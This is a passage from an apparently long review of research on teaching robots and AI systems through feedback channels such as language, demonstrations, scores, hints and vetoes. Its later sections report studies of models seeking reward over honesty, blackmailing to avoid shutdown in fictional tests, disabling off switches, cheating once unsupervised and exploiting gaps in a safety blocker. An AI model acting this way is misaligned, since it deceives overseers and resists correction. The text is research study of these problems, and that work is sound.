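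Participants in effect had two separate channels. They chose their messages from one menu of instructions and one of descriptions, so the learner never had to work out a message's type from free text. The study shows that people choose sensibly between the channels when they know how much the learner will have to do alone, but not that they would guess this correctly for a household robot, whose owner may not know what situations it will face.

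### When language beats demonstration

A demonstration is also tied to particular objects. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by varying how hard the teacher's rule was to convey. The game had eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Good objects were worth +1 and the others −1. In the easiest version, one feature decided the value. For example, all blue objects might be good. A harder rule might be that solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good. Some teachers sent chat messages after each round, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. At the end, the learners said which of the eight kinds were good.

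Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, learners who received messages gave more correct answers than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules got harder. Those who watched tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is.

There are 256 ways to divide eight kinds of object into good and bad. If a teacher collects all four good kinds, 16 divisions remain possible, because each of the other four could still be good or bad. The learner can narrow these down by assuming the teacher avoided the others on purpose, but the teacher may have run out of time. One sentence can specify the right division if the teacher and learner use the same words for the same features.

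The second experiment tested that condition. Half of the teachers could see where the good and bad objects were, but not their colours, shapes or fills. Those who used language did much worse, while those who demonstrated were largely unaffected. Unable to name the features, teachers wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help in the next round. One teacher did get the information across by typing out the value of every object in every round, but few people will do that much work.

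An earlier version of the game gave a similar result, as Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, reported. The average scores over ten rounds were:

| What the teacher could see | Chat | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Values, colours and shapes | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

Learners with no teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes did not raise scores on average. When the teachers could see them, chat and demonstration led to about the same total scores, but the learners had learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher with a full view gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape.

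Robots and their teachers often lack this common ground. A text box would not have helped the people who taught Koert's robot to sort objects by weight. A person may also care about things the robot has no sensor for.

These experiments are strong evidence about what each channel can convey, because the researchers assigned the rules and hid them from the learners. But the learners were people, who interpret words and actions much better than most programs do. Demonstrations were also unusually easy to give, since the teacher only had to steer a cartoon robot for eight seconds. About three-quarters of the demonstrations in the 2023 study achieved the highest possible score. The mushroom study and the three games with coloured shapes come from overlapping teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups would be.

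### What a demonstration leaves out

With a real robot arm, even someone who knows the goal may fail to demonstrate all of it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the distance to the laptop varies from one attempt to the next. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

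In the model, the effect of each feature on a demonstration depends on the product βθ, where θ is how much the person cares about the feature and β is how consistently they attend to it. A person with θ = 5 and β = 0.1 produces the same pattern as one with θ = 0.5 and β = 1. More demonstrations of the same kind can determine the product, 0.5, but not the two factors.

The robot therefore needs a different kind of message. Merker and colleagues have it look for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. They tested this request with 12 people who moved a real robot arm by hand. In a second condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without giving a reason, and in a third, it first showed what it had learned so far.

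Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation in words improved the learned reward on average, and the gain was small, at 0.021 on a scale where 1 covers the full range of possible results. Demonstrations that followed the other two requests made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. People apparently could not work out which feature the robot had misunderstood just by watching it make a mistake. The explanation always named the right feature in this study, which a deployed robot could not guarantee. The learning rule also gave extra weight to the named feature, so the improvement came from the request and the rule together.

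A robot can also resolve this uncertainty without asking for another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two routes that differ in the neglected feature and asks which is better. Twelve new participants answered ten such questions for each task. Targeting the questions and explaining which feature to focus on each made the learned reward more accurate, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanation makes the person's choice more like a critique, because it establishes which feature the person is judging.

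This focus can make it harder to weigh the named feature against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much it should count, and another preferred to balance the features without help. The simulations support their concern. When one feature was missing from the demonstrations, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the rest.

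### Demonstrations with a commentary

A teacher can also explain a demonstration while giving it. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) asked 20 experienced football players to teach a system tactics such as drawing a defender away from a teammate. Each person wore a headset that showed virtual players on a real lawn, acted out the tactic twice and described it aloud. A model that processes images and text turned the recordings into a program. The person could then inspect the program as a flow chart, watch an avatar carry it out and give corrections.

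The researchers measured fidelity in two ways. For *correctness*, players scored the avatar's behaviour against a list of requirements they had seen before teaching. For *completeness*, each player drew the decisions they had intended, and the researchers calculated how much of the drawing appeared in the program. Before any corrections, correctness averaged 70 per cent and completeness 77 per cent, with large differences between players.

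The quality of the commentary seems to explain some of these differences. Of the ten players whose programs scored above 80 per cent, nine explained the purpose of their actions, and seven covered more than one way the play could go. For example, a player might say to shoot if there is a clear path to the goal and otherwise to pass. A single demonstration can show only one of these outcomes.

Corrections raised completeness by an average of 17 percentage points among the 12 players in that analysis. Correctness rose by 7 points among 18 players, but that increase could have been due to chance. Seven of the 20 players improved on neither measure. In four cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never arose, and the system couldn't indicate which one. Two players wanted the avatar to run in a curve, which even clear teaching couldn't have achieved because the system's set of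 movements didn't include it.

In other cases, the system misread what people said. One player moved to the side of the field while staying close to a teammate, and told the system to "move around here". It learned to go to the side but not to stay close, so the avatar could end up far from the teammate. Another player finished a correction by saying "Okay, we can stop here", and the system cut the program short. The player was talking about the teaching session, but the system assigned the sentence to the wrong type.

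Every player both demonstrated and narrated, so the study can't show whether the combination works better than either alone. The players judged the results themselves. The researchers asked them not to change their tactics during the session, which made the scores before and after corrections comparable. But this also discouraged players from revising their aims, as people often do when they watch a system they are teaching fail.

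### The effort each method takes

A channel that conveys more information is of little use if people can't keep using it. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot how fast to move, how close to come and how often to announce what it was doing. Ten adults watched videos of the robot fetching things in a kitchen. Each filled in a questionnaire, compared pairs of settings, and commented freely in speech or text, in an order that varied between participants.

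| Method | Average time | What people completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All the settings |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | An average of 73 words |
| Pairwise choices | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

Free comments were much less tiring than pairwise choices. They took longer than the questionnaire, but people rated them as less demanding mentally and physically. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire, which Shankar and colleagues attribute to one person who had just done the pairwise task.

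The pairwise task was especially demanding because it asked people to compare every combination of settings. Merker's robot chose its questions and needed only ten per task, so the result doesn't show that comparisons have to be exhausting. The study also didn't compare how well the three methods captured what people wanted. Participants approved of the settings a language model derived from their comments, and occupational therapists judged those settings safe, but nobody tested settings from the other two methods.

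The October 2026 study by Merker and colleagues compares the effort of answering preference questions with the effort of giving corrective demonstrations. Both groups rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations, in which people moved the arm by hand. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, so the study gives little evidence that choosing between routes takes less thought than demonstrating one.

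The two groups of 12 came from separate studies, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. One group worked with a real arm and the other watched simulated routes on a screen. The large physical difference is still easy to believe, but the small mental difference could come from differences in the people or the setting. The researchers did not test which group's messages gave the robot a more accurate reward.

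### How far a sentence should reach

Comments such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" are easy to give but ambiguous. The person may want the robot to slow down everywhere, only when it approaches them, or only when it comes from the side where they can't move away. Shankar and colleagues found in early tests that a language model made serious errors when it turned such comments straight into rules. In the final system, the model first infers what the person needs from the comment and their medical background, then writes a default setting with exceptions. Two experts checked 42 of these inferred preferences against the resulting rules and found that the rules reflected all of them. They did not check the earlier step from comment to preference, where vague wording can cause errors. The evidence for that step is the approval of the participants and therapists.

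A learner can also infer too much from what the teacher leaves out. The pragmatic learner in the game with coloured shapes did well by assuming that unmentioned shapes were not worth collecting. This assumption suits a game in which teachers name the best shapes and little else matters. But if a person tells a household robot to keep away from the laptop, the robot would be wrong to infer that it may bump into the cat.

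Storing a comment with its context can limit which later tasks it affects. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026), 20 people watched a simulated robot and could interrupt it at any time to give advice in their own words. A language model paraphrased each comment and labelled it with the action, the objects and the scene. The robot then tried the same step again with the comment available. The labels help it decide whether the advice applies to a later task, although someone still has to choose how similar the two scenes must be.

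*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows what can happen when these errors accumulate. Participants typed a series of corrections and gave demonstrations to teach a simulated robot arm preferences such as keeping away from electronics when carrying coffee. Several learning methods got worse as the series went on because they kept adding features irrelevant to what the person wanted. The new method, FLEX, learned the preference by the end and kept performing well, even though people's wording was imprecise. But participants could see the robot's current route next to the ideal one, so they knew what to correct. A robot's owner sees only the current route, and may not notice that a preference is missing until the robot violates it.

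## Training experiments with simulated teachers and written guidance

Simulated teachers let researchers compare channels on equal terms and at a scale that volunteers could not match. A person teaching a robot gets tired, presses the wrong button and can send perhaps a few hundred messages in a session, whereas a program can send 10,000 messages of each type, make mistakes at a rate the researcher sets, and teach every learner in exactly the same way.

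A simulated teacher sends only the feedback its designer programmed it to send. If it writes a useful correction after every mistake, the experiment can measure how much those corrections help, but not whether a person would have written them. It also won't praise a robot for what the robot is about to do unless someone programs it to.

### Six types of message from one hidden reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback on ten simulated tasks. Six tasks involve a body, such as a two-legged walker, learning to move, three involve driving in traffic, and one uses a robot arm. A program acted as the teacher and had access to each task's true reward, which was hidden from the learner. The program took stretches of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from models at different stages of training and turned them into feedback.

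| Type | How the program produces it | What the reward model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts the stretch's total reward into one of ten equal bands, scored 1 to 10 | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Picks the stretch with the higher reward, skipping near-ties | Rank the chosen stretch higher |
| Correction | Lets an expert model start from the same point, and keeps the result if it earns more | Rank the expert's version above the original |
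| Demonstration | Uses the expert's version alone | Rank it above random behaviour |
| Description | Groups similar situations and actions, and gives each group's average reward | Predict the average |
| Descriptive preference | Compares the average rewards of two groups | Rank the better group higher |

The four types that involve a ranking use the Bradley–Terry rule, in line with Jeon and colleagues' idea of treating messages as choices. For each type, the researchers trained a reward model on 10,000 messages, trained a new learner to maximize the predicted reward, and then judged the learner by the true reward.

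In three tasks, some types of feedback produced learners as good as the experts. In others, such as the simulated swimmer and the four-legged "ant", learners did much worse than with the true reward. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually worked best, although demonstrations worked best for the swimmer.

These results do not show that people should describe more and compare less. A "description" here is the average true reward for a cluster of joint angles and motor commands, which nobody could estimate. It also applies to a single moment, whereas a rating gives one number for as many as 50 steps, and the learner must work out which steps mattered. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. They also used the same number of messages for every type of feedback,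 although 10,000 corrections would take a person far longer than 10,000 comparisons.

The researchers then added random errors to the rewards behind the messages. Reward models trained on descriptions were the most robust, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it stops the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between almost equally good options. Unlike these random errors, the errors caused by overloading are systematic.

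A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the learner performed. The learner did poorly on the ant task even though the predicted rewards closely followed the true ones. On the simulated humanoid task, reward models trained on demonstrations matched the true reward much less well, but the learner came close to the expert's performance.

Both results have a plausible explanation. Researchers check the match on behaviour they have already collected, while the learner looks for whatever scores highest, including behaviour nobody has collected. A few large errors on uncollected behaviour can spoil an otherwise accurate model. But a model that gives 1 to anything an expert might do and 0 to everything else would match a finely graded reward badly and still lead the learner in the right direction. A study that judges channels only by how well the learner recovers the reward may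 therefore rank them differently from one that tests behaviour.

Combining the channels gave mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of all six reward models, and in a second version gave less weight to uncertain predictions. For the simulated half-cheetah, the combination matched the best single feedback type. For the two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better together than all six.

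This is a weak test of the case for separate channels, because all six types of feedback came from the same hidden reward and the program never mistook one type for another. People might use different channels because they have different things to say. Metz and colleagues call for studies with human teachers to learn what errors people make.

### Marking an answer word by word

Feedback to a language model can be ordinary text. A method called *self-distillation* turns that text into a judgement on each part of an answer. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes one and receives the feedback "Don't include n."

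The method then gives the same model the request together with the feedback, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each piece of its original answer. It doesn't need a new answer. Each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, gets an advantage:

A = ln [ P(token | request, feedback, answer so far) / P(token | request, answer so far) ]

Suppose the model gives the plus sign in "n + 1" a probability of 0.9 without the feedback and 0.2 with it. The plus sign's advantage is ln(0.2 / 0.9), or about −1.5, so training makes it less likely. If the word "return" has the same probability in both cases, its advantage is zero and training doesn't change its probability. A thumbs-down would have penalized both tokens equally. The full method also adjusts other tokens the model might have written in the same place.

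Hübotter and colleagues tested this on 131 competitive programming problems. The teacher was a program that ran the model's code and returned messages such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the error. A model with eight billion parameters reached 48.8 per cent accuracy when trained this way, compared with 41.2 per cent under a standard method that used only a score. It needed a quarter as many attempts to match the standard method's final accuracy.

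The experiments with human teachers rarely separated the value of extra information from the value of knowing what it refers to. Here the researchers separated them by averaging the advantages of all the tokens in an answer into one number, so that the error message still affected the verdict but no longer pointed to a particular place. This version beat the standard method, and the versions that judged each token did better than both. The error message therefore helped both by informing the verdict on the whole answer and by showing which parts of the answer it applied to.

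Combining different kinds of feedback also improved accuracy. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with error messages alone, 42.6 per cent with one of the model's own successful answers as an example, and 48.3 per cent with both. An error message is similar to a critique, and a successful answer to a demonstration, although here the learner produced it. Unlike the averaged reward models, a language model can read the two together and use one to interpret the other.

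The method depends on the model understanding the feedback. Its advantage shrank with smaller models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters learned better from scores alone. Adding the ordinary score back in helped the weakest model in that comparison but slightly hurt the stronger ones. So a second channel can hurt performance when the first already carries the same verdict in more detail. Error messages are unusually good feedback, though, because they are direct, immediate and relevant.

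### A score and a hint from the same reply

People who use a chat assistant have one text box for everything. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, leave the box as it is and separate the messages afterwards. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it:

1. The assistant answers, and the user replies.
2. A judge, which is also a language model, reads the answer and the reply and gives a score of 1, −1 or 0.
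3. The judge decides whether the reply contains anything that would have improved the answer. If it does, the judge produces candidate hints of one to three sentences.
4. The system adds each hint to the original request and calculates which tokens the assistant would now favour. It keeps the hint whose favoured tokens overlap most with the assistant's own, because a hint that pulls the model too far from its usual behaviour makes training unstable.
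5. Training uses the score to make the whole answer more or less likely, and the hinted model's probabilities to adjust individual tokens.

A reply such as "thanks, looks good" yields only a score. "You should have checked the file first" yields a score and a hint.

Suppose the assistant opens an answer with a bold heading 40 per cent of the time and with a plain sentence 10 per cent of the time. After a hint to avoid formatting, these probabilities become 5 and 45 per cent. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about −2.1 and 1.5. The system limits these to −1 and 1, to reduce the damage one extreme hint can do, and weights each by the opening's original probability, so the push against the heading is four times as strong as the push towards the plain sentence. The score of −1, meanwhile, counts against the entire answer, including any correct arithmetic in it.

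The researchers tested the system with three simulated users, all played by a larger language model. A student wanted help with maths homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. No user stated their preference in the first message. The system succeeded once the assistant's first answer met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took, over five trials.

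| What the system used | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints together worked better than either alone. Hints carry more information, but many replies don't contain one, while almost every reply can produce a score. The stronger programming models showed the opposite result, because every failed attempt came with an error message and the score added little.

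The memory systems store notes about the user and add them to later requests, without training the model. With a separate model for each user, they did about as well as scores and hints together, and for the student Mem0 was faster, at 13.4 sessions against 19.2. Training did better only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are linked, so learning one helps with the others. They also point out that stored notes make every later request longer. For a single user with a simple preference, though, writing the advice down may be enough.

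The benefit of hints also depended heavily on how they were chosen and on the learning rule. With a larger model, choosing the hint by overlap took 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 for choosing it at random and 15.8 for using scores alone, so random hints were no better than scores alone. In another test, the researchers let the hint affect only the tokens the assistant had written, instead of its four likeliest choices at each point, and the average rose from 10.3 sessions to 31.0. If they had tried only that version, they might have concluded that advice in words was useless.

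The judge can also reintroduce the confusion between guidance and criticism that it is supposed to remove, because its instructions count any request for a change as negative feedback. This works for these simulated users, who ask for a rewrite only when they are dissatisfied. But a real person may like an email and then ask for a shorter version to send to someone else, and the system would record that guidance as criticism.

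The simulated users were also unusually helpful. Under their scripts, they had to keep asking for rewrites until the answer was good enough, and they could not fix it themselves. Real users often fix the answer themselves or give up, which leaves the system with nothing to learn from.

The success tests were also crude. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" In one comment, the trained model credited a student's precision for some fractions cancelling out, which is friendly but might not be feedback a real teacher would endorse.

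### Training on whatever the user writes next

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) replace the judge with the model itself, which sees the user's next message and infers what it implies about the previous answer. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and replies "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less likely. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as what 27 × 4 is, the probabilities of the words in the previous answer barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

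For part of their evidence, they trained several models on 14,000 logged conversations with real people, selected from ordinary chats by filtering for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. Only about 3 per cent of the chats passed the filter. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of answer quality, a model with eight billion parameters rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and one with four billion rose from 37.9 to 46.1. Training the smaller model to imitate the logged answers cut its score to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from what the users wrote in response.

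Unfiltered chats raised the larger model's score less, to 50.7, and slightly lowered its results in maths and coding. The experiment used real messages, but its tests measured general answer quality, not whether the people in the logs would have been happier with the new model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested that kind of fidelity, again with simulated users, who had a hidden preference for short, casual summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the users' preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But the same language model played both the users and the judge, so this mainly shows that the method can learn a preference that a user keeps expressing.

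The method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt at manipulation. Someone who keeps rewarding evasive or unsafe answers could train the model to give more of them.

### Thanks for a failure

A polite user can mislead a learner without meaning to. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The model was scored from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched new requests. After 14 days, models trained on attempts that had truly succeeded scored 63 on average. Models that judged their own work scored 27, and untrained ones scored 14.

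Kongsilp then built a separate judge that saw only the request and the user's reaction, and gave the simulated shoppers more human manners. Three of five models collapsed to almost zero after the first night. In one case the model had bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge counted this as a complete success. This is overloading in words, because the shopper's thanks were a courtesy and the judge treated them as an evaluation.

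An improved judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8 per cent, but it also missed more real approval. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but they had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. The judge was accepting only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

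In a customer service task, the customers couldn't see the database that the model was supposed to change, so even a perfect reading of the user wasn't enough to tell whether the model had succeeded. A customer who wanted to cancel some flights sincerely thanked the model, although it hadn't completed the task. About 80 per cent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures of this kind. A separate "Did this solve your problem?" button would have had the same fault, because the customers believed their problems had been solved.

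The larger of two models fell from 23 to 4 per cent on the test tasks after learning from these reactions. Models of the same size that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13 per cent, so false thanks can't explain the whole decline. The shopping results are limited too, because nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase at all, and Kongsilp chose how often the shoppers would be polite about a failure. Measuring how often that happens in practice would require real customers.

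### When the score and the instructions disagree

So far, the score and the written guidance have mostly agreed. When they do, a model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does whatever earns a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two models apart. The researchers worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated process called the *grader* scores the model's answers.

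The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

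The researchers needed the parties' preferences to contrast because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. In early tests, a model that had learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. The researchers also did not state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and choose the answer that looked best.

Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

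For choices of coding style, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, where f is a style and R is how often the model uses it:

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants f, grader doesn't)

Here logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a style is already very common or very rare. On the same scale, the gap in the promise test is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also favoured the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers more than the early ones did, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

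These were research versions, and the documents gave them false beliefs about an explicit conflict, so the 87 per cent figure does not estimate how often a released model breaks promises. But the result bears directly on separate channels, because a model can fully understand a developer's explanation of what it should do and still follow the score when the two conflict. In this run, more reinforcement learning made that more likely.

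### Examples, reasons and documents

Written guidance can also shape behaviour in situations the training never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

The researchers first trained on about 10,000 generated examples of similar cases, in which an assistant faced such a temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still resisted every time but more often explained why, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Explanations seemed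 to help in the football study too.

In a very different set of examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases with reasons, which had reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the reasoning mattered at least as much as the choice of situation.

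The two kinds of training differed more on a broader audit that resembled neither set of examples. Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour there, while training on the advice examples produced the best overall result. The test-like examples did little for fidelity to intent and made the original test less useful for finding problems.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was designed around the test. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with the 22 per cent above, because this experiment started from a less fully trained model and measured only blackmail. Models learned the facts in the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions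 and answers.

The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict the results with o3, because that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a reward in training tasks that encourage it.

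## Experiments on vetoes and takeovers

A veto takes effect immediately, unlike scores, hints and documents, which change what a learner does in future. If the owner of the mopping robot presses stop at the edge of the carpet, the carpet stays dry even if the robot learns nothing. A thumbs-down comes after the carpet is wet, and a robot that learns by trial and error usually has to wet the carpet many times before it learns not to.

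A veto also changes the learner's experience, even if nobody scores the veto. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, for which it gets no reward. The person only wants to get the robot out of the rain and has no objection to its choice of job. But the shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

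### Learning rules that ignore a stop

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this problem in general. In their model, the learner has a policy π, but someone may replace its chosen action before it takes effect. P(a | π, s) is the probability that the learner ends up taking action a in state s. Several standard learning rules find equally good policies when nobody interferes, but Langlois and Everitt proved that these rules can find different policies when someone does.

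Suppose the mopping robot is at the living room door. The designer forgot to include wet carpets in the reward, so the robot earns 10 for crossing the carpet to the cupboard and only 5 for taking the longer route over the tiles. When the robot heads for the carpet, the owner stops it at the edge half the time, and it earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

Q-learning values walking up to the carpet by the best action available there:

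0.9 × max(10, 0) = 9

This is more than 5, so the robot keeps heading for the carpet, however often the owner stops it. Sarsa, a closely related rule, uses the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced stop:

0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5

This is less than 5, so the robot takes the tiles.

Sarsa seems to have learned the right behavior, but this can change if the robot can also cover its stop button before it sets off, at a penalty of 3. Nobody can then stop it, so covering the button and crossing the carpet is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. A Sarsa learner that discovers this option will take it. A Q-learner has no reason to, because it already values the ordinary route at 9.

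Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not, but gains it if its updates use an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the forced one. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to many other interventions, including those of a supervisor who examines the whole policy before deciding whether to step in.

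They also tested four learning rules on three small tasks. In the first, the learner could disable an off switch that might otherwise halt it. In the second, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. In the third, it chose between a simulated job and a better-paid real one, and could cheat at either. If it chose the real job, a supervisor first tested it in the simulation and stopped it if it cheated there.

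| Learning rule | Off switch | Whisky | Supervised job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Chooses the real job, cheats in the test and gets caught |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's action | Leaves it alone | Drinks it | Same as Q-learning |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | Disables it | Avoids it | Chooses the simulated job and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the highest total reward | Disables it | Avoids it | Behaves in the test, then cheats at the real job |

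All 100 training runs gave the same results for the supervised job. Q-learning earned less than the evolution strategies, but Langlois and Everitt call its behaviour arguably preferable because it exposes the flaw in the reward. The disadvantage, shown in the whisky experiment, is that a learner that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself.

The guarantee holds only if, when the owner stops the robot, the log records the resulting 0 under standing still, which is what the robot actually did. If the log records it under crossing, the estimate for crossing settles at 5 and walking up to the carpet is worth only 4.5. A robot trained with Q-learning then avoids the owner, just as one trained with Sarsa does.

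The proofs also require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so Orseau and Armstrong let the probability of an interruption approach certainty only gradually. Someone guarding against a catastrophe can't occasionally leave the learner uninterrupted to improve its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and include the usual methods for training language models, can easily be made safely interruptible.

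### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train learners that never caused a catastrophe, even at the start of training. They used three Atari games and the following procedure:

1. A person watches a new learner play a slowed-down game. If the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the learner receives a penalty.
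2. A classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block some safe actions in order to miss as few dangerous ones as possible.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the learner trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Two of the researchers provided the oversight, which took about four and a half hours. For comparison, they also trained learners that received penalties but could cause catastrophes after the person left, and learners with no oversight.

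Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners with the Blocker caused none in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, or in Space Invaders, where it meant shooting the player's own barriers. These learners still became good at both games. Penalties alone prevented most catastrophes, but learners kept causing them at a low rate.

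In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. A learner that avoids a catastrophe stops seeing examples of it, and further training gradually erases what it learned. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action sometimes rose from one in a billion to 0.3. A learner with a Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. The penalty in Pong was larger than anything the learner could gain by ignoring it, so a bigger penalty would probably not have helped. In Space Invaders the comparison is less fair, because the software limited every penalty to 1.

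The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. A learner can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of this level than by going on to the harder second one. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the learner discovered a position that the Blocker apparently did not classify as dangerous: it moved along the top of the screen and waited in the corner for the Coyote. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

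The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but some deaths still occurred. The learner didn't need a plan to defeat the Blocker, because it found a gap through random exploration and the game's score reinforced exploiting it. Such gaps matter most when the reward favours the outcome the veto is supposed to prevent.

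Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

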